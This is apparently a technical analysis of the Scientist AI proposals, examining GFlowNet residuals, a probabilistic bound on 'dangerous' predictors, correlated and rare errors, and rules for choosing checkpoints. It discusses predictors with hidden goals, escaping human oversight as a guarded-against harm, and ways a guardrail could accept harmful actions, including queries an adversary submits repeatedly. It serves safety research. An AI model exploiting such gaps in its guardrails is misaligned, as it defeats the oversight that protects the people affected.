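The February 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes GFlowNets among its training methods. It argues that more compute brings the network closer to the right probabilities, because a training loss of zero gives exactly those probabilities. Hu and colleagues note that this guarantee doesn't show how an imperfectly trained sampler behaves.

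With finite compute, a network may find a region of good theories but get the probabilities within it slightly wrong. The 2025 paper proposes putting a confidence interval around each predicted harm probability and using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. A network may also miss a region entirely, and an interval based only on the theories it found can't reveal that. The paper acknowledges that only trying every theory would guarantee finding all the good ones. It suggests giving the network every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it evaluates at least those.

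The 2025 paper also calls for an objective with a single solution, so that a hidden goal can't affect the choice between equally good answers. The one exception is a question whose condition x has probability zero. The probability of y given x is then 0/0, so any answer satisfies the objective. Avoiding these inconsistent questions removes this freedom. A trained network has a weaker form of it on questions that almost never come up in training, because wrong answers to them add almost nothing to the loss.

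*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a generator, which freely proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, since a misleading argument does no damage if the estimator evaluates it correctly. The paper compares this to proof systems in computer science, where a trustworthy verifier can use advice from an untrusted prover.

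The division protects against bad proposals but not against missing ones. Suppose the posterior gives 5% probability to a hypothesis under which an action causes harm 90% of the time, and otherwise the action causes harm 0.1% of the time. The correct harm probability is 4.6%. If the generator never proposes that hypothesis, an estimator that averages over the hypotheses it receives will return 0.1%, even though it correctly evaluates each of them.

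*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument that doesn't require a GFlowNet. The argument requires only a training objective J that is never negative and equals zero only if the predictor's answer matches the posterior on every query. Results about GFlowNet residuals therefore apply directly to the 2025 proposal, but they apply to the 2026 argument only if the developer builds J from a balance residual. The averaging problem affects the 2026 argument either way, because J is a per-query loss averaged over a training distribution of queries.

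LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice.

### A bound in which the loss does not appear

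Bengio and colleagues start from a harmful event H that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. Under the guardrail, the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, log[p/(1 − p)], by α or more compared with withholding it. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers it releases under this guardrail together raise the log-odds of H, computed from the true posterior, by more than a limit A_safe.

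Training is partly random, so the question is how likely a run is to produce a dangerous predictor. The argument sorts all possible predictors into bands of nearly equal J and defines two quantities:

- R_shell is the fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones in a band, for whichever band has the highest fraction.
- C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can raise that fraction within any band.

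At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, and an average over bands can't exceed that. For example, if in every band at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training raises that fraction at most 1,000-fold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

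J does not appear on the right-hand side of this bound, so reporting a J of 0.001 instead of 10 does not tighten it. Training to a lower loss moves the predictor into a different band, but the limit is the same for every band.

### What a low loss can contribute

A low loss matters more in a simpler argument that Bengio and colleagues offer as a fallback. If the predictor approaches the posterior on all the relevant queries, its guarded behaviour approaches that of the posterior. So if the guarded posterior is safe, the predictor is safe in the limit. This argument needs neither C_bad nor R_shell, but it applies only in the limit, so it leaves open what a small, nonzero loss implies.

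A low loss may also help in a refined version of the bound, which treats each band B separately. The probability that a predictor in that band is dangerous is at most

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B].

Here d_B is roughly the number of possible queries, and Ψ_B measures how quickly harmful patterns of error become rare as that number grows. N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that could produce H. K_B^μ allows for a random initialisation that favours dangerous predictors, and K_B(t) allows for training that happens to favour them.

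Bengio and colleagues work out Ψ_B for an idealised band in which errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Suppose errors have 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for H. On average, 1% of the squared error then falls on those 100. If H requires 5% to fall there, the formula limits the dangerous fraction to about 10⁻⁹⁰. If H requires only 1.2%, the limit is 0.39, so high dimension alone doesn't make dangerous predictors rare.

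Low loss can determine which of those two cases holds. Suppose J is the total squared error, and H needs 0.006 of it on the critical dimensions. That is 1.2% of the total when J is 0.5, and 5% when J is 0.12. If J is below 0.006, no predictor has enough error to be dangerous. This is the best case for a low loss, and it depends on J penalising harmful errors as much as any others. Bengio and colleagues warn that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

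### Errors that arrive together

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the scale with a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to many users requires the predictor to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative.

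Assuming independent errors is unreliable for a neural network, because the same parameters produce every answer. A network that misses slowly building harm in one conversation will probably miss it in others. If one predictor in 1,000 misses such harm in general, R_shell is at least 0.001, however many conversations the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues count such a shared error as dangerous but argue that it would be rare, because the objective also penalises contradictions between paraphrases and related statements. That is plausible for errors that make the predictor contradict itself, but a network could underestimate a type of harm without contradicting itself.

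The guardrail rule can create a shared error too. A network that gives every question the same probability never shows an increase in harm from any answer, so it never withholds one. Those uninformative answers may do little damage by themselves, but if the same comparison decided whether to allow another system's actions, it would allow all of them. Many untrained networks might then count as dangerous, and R_shell, which covers every band that random initialisation can reach, could be close to 1. A separate limit on the absolute probability of harm would help, because an untrained network that answers 0.5 to everything would block everything.

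### Which terms anyone can measure

J is the easiest quantity to estimate from a sample of queries, provided the loss can be computed without knowing the posterior. The main advantage of a balance residual here is that it meets this condition.

Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute R_shell or C_bad in practice. They propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Random sampling doesn't help much, because randomly initialised networks almost never land in a low-loss band.

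A developer could instead estimate the left-hand side of the bound directly by sampling trained predictors. If 1,000 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of getting one is at most about 0.3%. That would require 1,000 runs and a reliable way to recognise a dangerous predictor, and 0.3% is still far higher than the probabilities in the theoretical argument.

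For C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with similar losses and testing whether anything the optimiser responds to, such as gradient size or curvature, predicts which ones are dangerous. If one of these properties predicts this well, that would be a warning that training can favour the dangerous ones. Formally, C_bad only has to be finite, but that isn't enough to make the bound useful. For example, if R_shell is 10⁻⁹ and C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1.

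The argument also requires the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail, which no residual can show. Suppose each release raises the log-odds of H by just under 0.01, and these increases add up over 1,000 releases. The total is about 10, enough to turn a probability of one in a million into about 2%. The same accumulation could occur with a zero-loss predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment must establish how the individual increases combine, and could then budget A_safe across the releases.

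### A rare error inside a low average

Suppose one query in a million has a residual of −10 and every other residual is zero. The mean squared residual is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001. If the residual is an error in log-odds, a true harm probability of 50% is estimated as about 0.005%. A guardrail that handled ten million queries a day would receive this query about ten times. Somebody looking for harmful actions that the guardrail accepts could submit it far more often.

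The bound on dangerous predictors doesn't cover this error either. It concerns harms that need many coordinated mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest, uncoordinated ones. They acknowledge that their accuracy guarantee holds over the distribution of queries, so a predictor may be overconfident on rare ones. Neither argument therefore rules out an isolated but serious mistake, and only a direct test or a wide safety margin is likely to catch it.

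They reduce the problem by requiring that queries about harm make up at least a share τ_s of the training distribution. Since losses can't be negative, the mean loss on those queries is at most J/τ_s. With a J of 0.0001 and a share of 1%, that is 0.01. But this limits only the average, so one harm query in 10,000 could still have a residual of 10.

The developer can't give H as much weight as they like. Bengio and colleagues require the query distribution to stay the same under any relabeling of future outcomes that preserves their prior probabilities. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to drift up or down, and H is the event that it reaches +10, queries about −10 must get the same weight as the matching queries about +10. If H has 99 such counterparts, queries about H can get at most 1% of the total weight.

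A larger query space makes a particular harmful pattern rarer among possible predictors, but it also makes the pattern harder to see in the average loss. For example, 10,000 coordinated errors of size 10 raise the mean square by 1 across a million equally weighted queries, which is easy to notice, but by only 0.0001 across ten billion.

### From a distance to a probability of harm

A bound on total variation distance gives only a weak bound on the probability of harm. The certificate from held-out draws bounded the distance at 0.113. If the sampler gives harm a probability of 0.001, the posterior probability could be as high as 0.114. A guardrail that added 0.113 to every estimate would block every action at a 1% threshold, including one with an estimated harm probability of zero.

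The same measurements support a much better limit for rare events. Suppose |h| is at most c except on trajectories with total probability ε under the target and η under the sampler. Wherever the residual is small, the target's probability is at most e^(2c)/(1 − η) times the sampler's. Everywhere else, the target has at most ε in total. So

harm under the target ≤ e^(2c)/(1 − η) × harm under the sampler + ε.

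With c = 0.05 and 1,000 clean draws from each side, ε and η are each at most 0.0037. An estimate of 0.001 then corresponds to at most 0.0048, instead of 0.114, so such an action could pass a 1% threshold.

Most of the 0.0048 is ε, so lowering c would barely reduce it. Bringing the limit down to 0.002 would take about 4,200 clean draws from the target.

Computing a residual for a guardrail's actual queries may be harder than this suggests. These queries are about what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, including answers it wouldn't normally give. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such counterfactual questions is still an open problem.

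### Rejecting a checkpoint without selecting for consequences

The Scientist AI design restricts how developers may use test results. It requires what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, which means that training must not favour a predictor because of what happens, or what somebody expects or wants to happen, after it answers. The rule covers the choice of checkpoint as well as the loss. Without it, a predictor could score well by influencing the world. For example, a price forecast can come true because traders believed it, so keeping the checkpoint with the most accurate forecasts after release could favour one that moves the market.

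Checkpoint selection may therefore use only metrics from the fixed dataset, which makes independent checks harder. The easiest permitted metric is J, which training has already reduced, and some of the more independent checks would use information that the rule excludes.

| Check | May it decide which checkpoint to keep? |
|---|---|
| Residual on held-out trajectories | Yes, if the dataset and prior stay fixed |
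| A separately written reward calculation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Calibration on data simulated from the prior | Probably, since it uses no deployment results |
| Accuracy on a fixed set of questions | Yes, if the answers come from the fixed dataset |
| Forecast error after release | No |
| A test of whether releasing the predictor would cause harm | No, on a literal reading |

The entry for calibration is uncertain because the simulated data are not part of the fixed dataset. But Bengio and colleagues say permissible training depends only on the dataset and the prior, and simulating from the prior fits that description. Holding out trajectories or queries has an advantage over holding out dataset records, because removing records changes the posterior that the predictor should match.

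The last row is the most awkward because Bengio and colleagues themselves propose searching for dangerous predictors to test their claim about R_shell. If a search finds one, discarding it and keeping another checkpoint would select a predictor for its expected consequences. Treating the discovery as evidence against the safety argument and stopping to reconsider the design would avoid that selection.

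They reply to the general worry by separating training from deployment. Consequences observed after release may enter a later, larger dataset as ordinary records, but they can't influence the current training run. The code around the predictor may take consequences into account, because its criteria are explicit and people can audit them. Acceptable criteria include J, calibration metrics, fixed test suites and the predictor's own harm estimates.

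This reply allows an outside test used only to decide whether to deploy. However, a developer who keeps training new predictors until one passes is also selecting among them, and the requirements don't specify when repeated rejection becomes a forbidden signal.

Rejecting a few models seems to weaken the bound only slightly. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models passed the test. Keeping only those models can raise the share of dangerous ones by a factor of at most 1/0.18, or 5.6, even if every dangerous model passes. Choosing among 20 checkpoints by any rule raises the bound at most 20-fold, because the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is no more than 20 times the bound for each. That increase hardly matters if the bound for each is one in a billion, but if shared blind spots make it one in 1,000, the chance of choosing a dangerous checkpoint could reach 2%. Training on the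 test has no such small limit, because it can use the test result at every update.

A reasonable compromise is to let an outside team reject a finished predictor, count the rejections, and keep the details from whoever trains the next one. The formal requirements do not clearly allow this, but it preserves most of their purpose. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Scientist AI and system-level assurance as complementary, with independent verification and operational controls around the predictor.

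### What a residual-based claim should record

A safety argument that relies on a residual should record five things:

- The checkpoint. Identify the frozen network, including Z_θ and P_B, and the exact versions of the loss and the reward code. Further training, however brief, requires a new measurement.
- The source of the trajectories. List each source separately, with the number of draws, and record whether its distribution stayed fixed. A figure from the training log also needs a record of how the training distribution changed. For a predictor, give the distribution of queries and the share that concern harm.
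- The tail values. Give the largest |h|, the share of trajectories above a threshold chosen in advance, and every residual on the cases that matter most for safety. If nothing exceeded the threshold, give the upper limit that the sample size supports, rather than zero.
- The number of looks. Count the checkpoints and failed runs as well as earlier uses of the same test set. State what the developers learned from each result and whether they changed the training afterwards.
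- Who ran the test. State whether the same people trained the sampler, and which code, data and reward model the test shares with it. Evidence that the reward itself is right needs a separate entry, because no residual can detect an error there.
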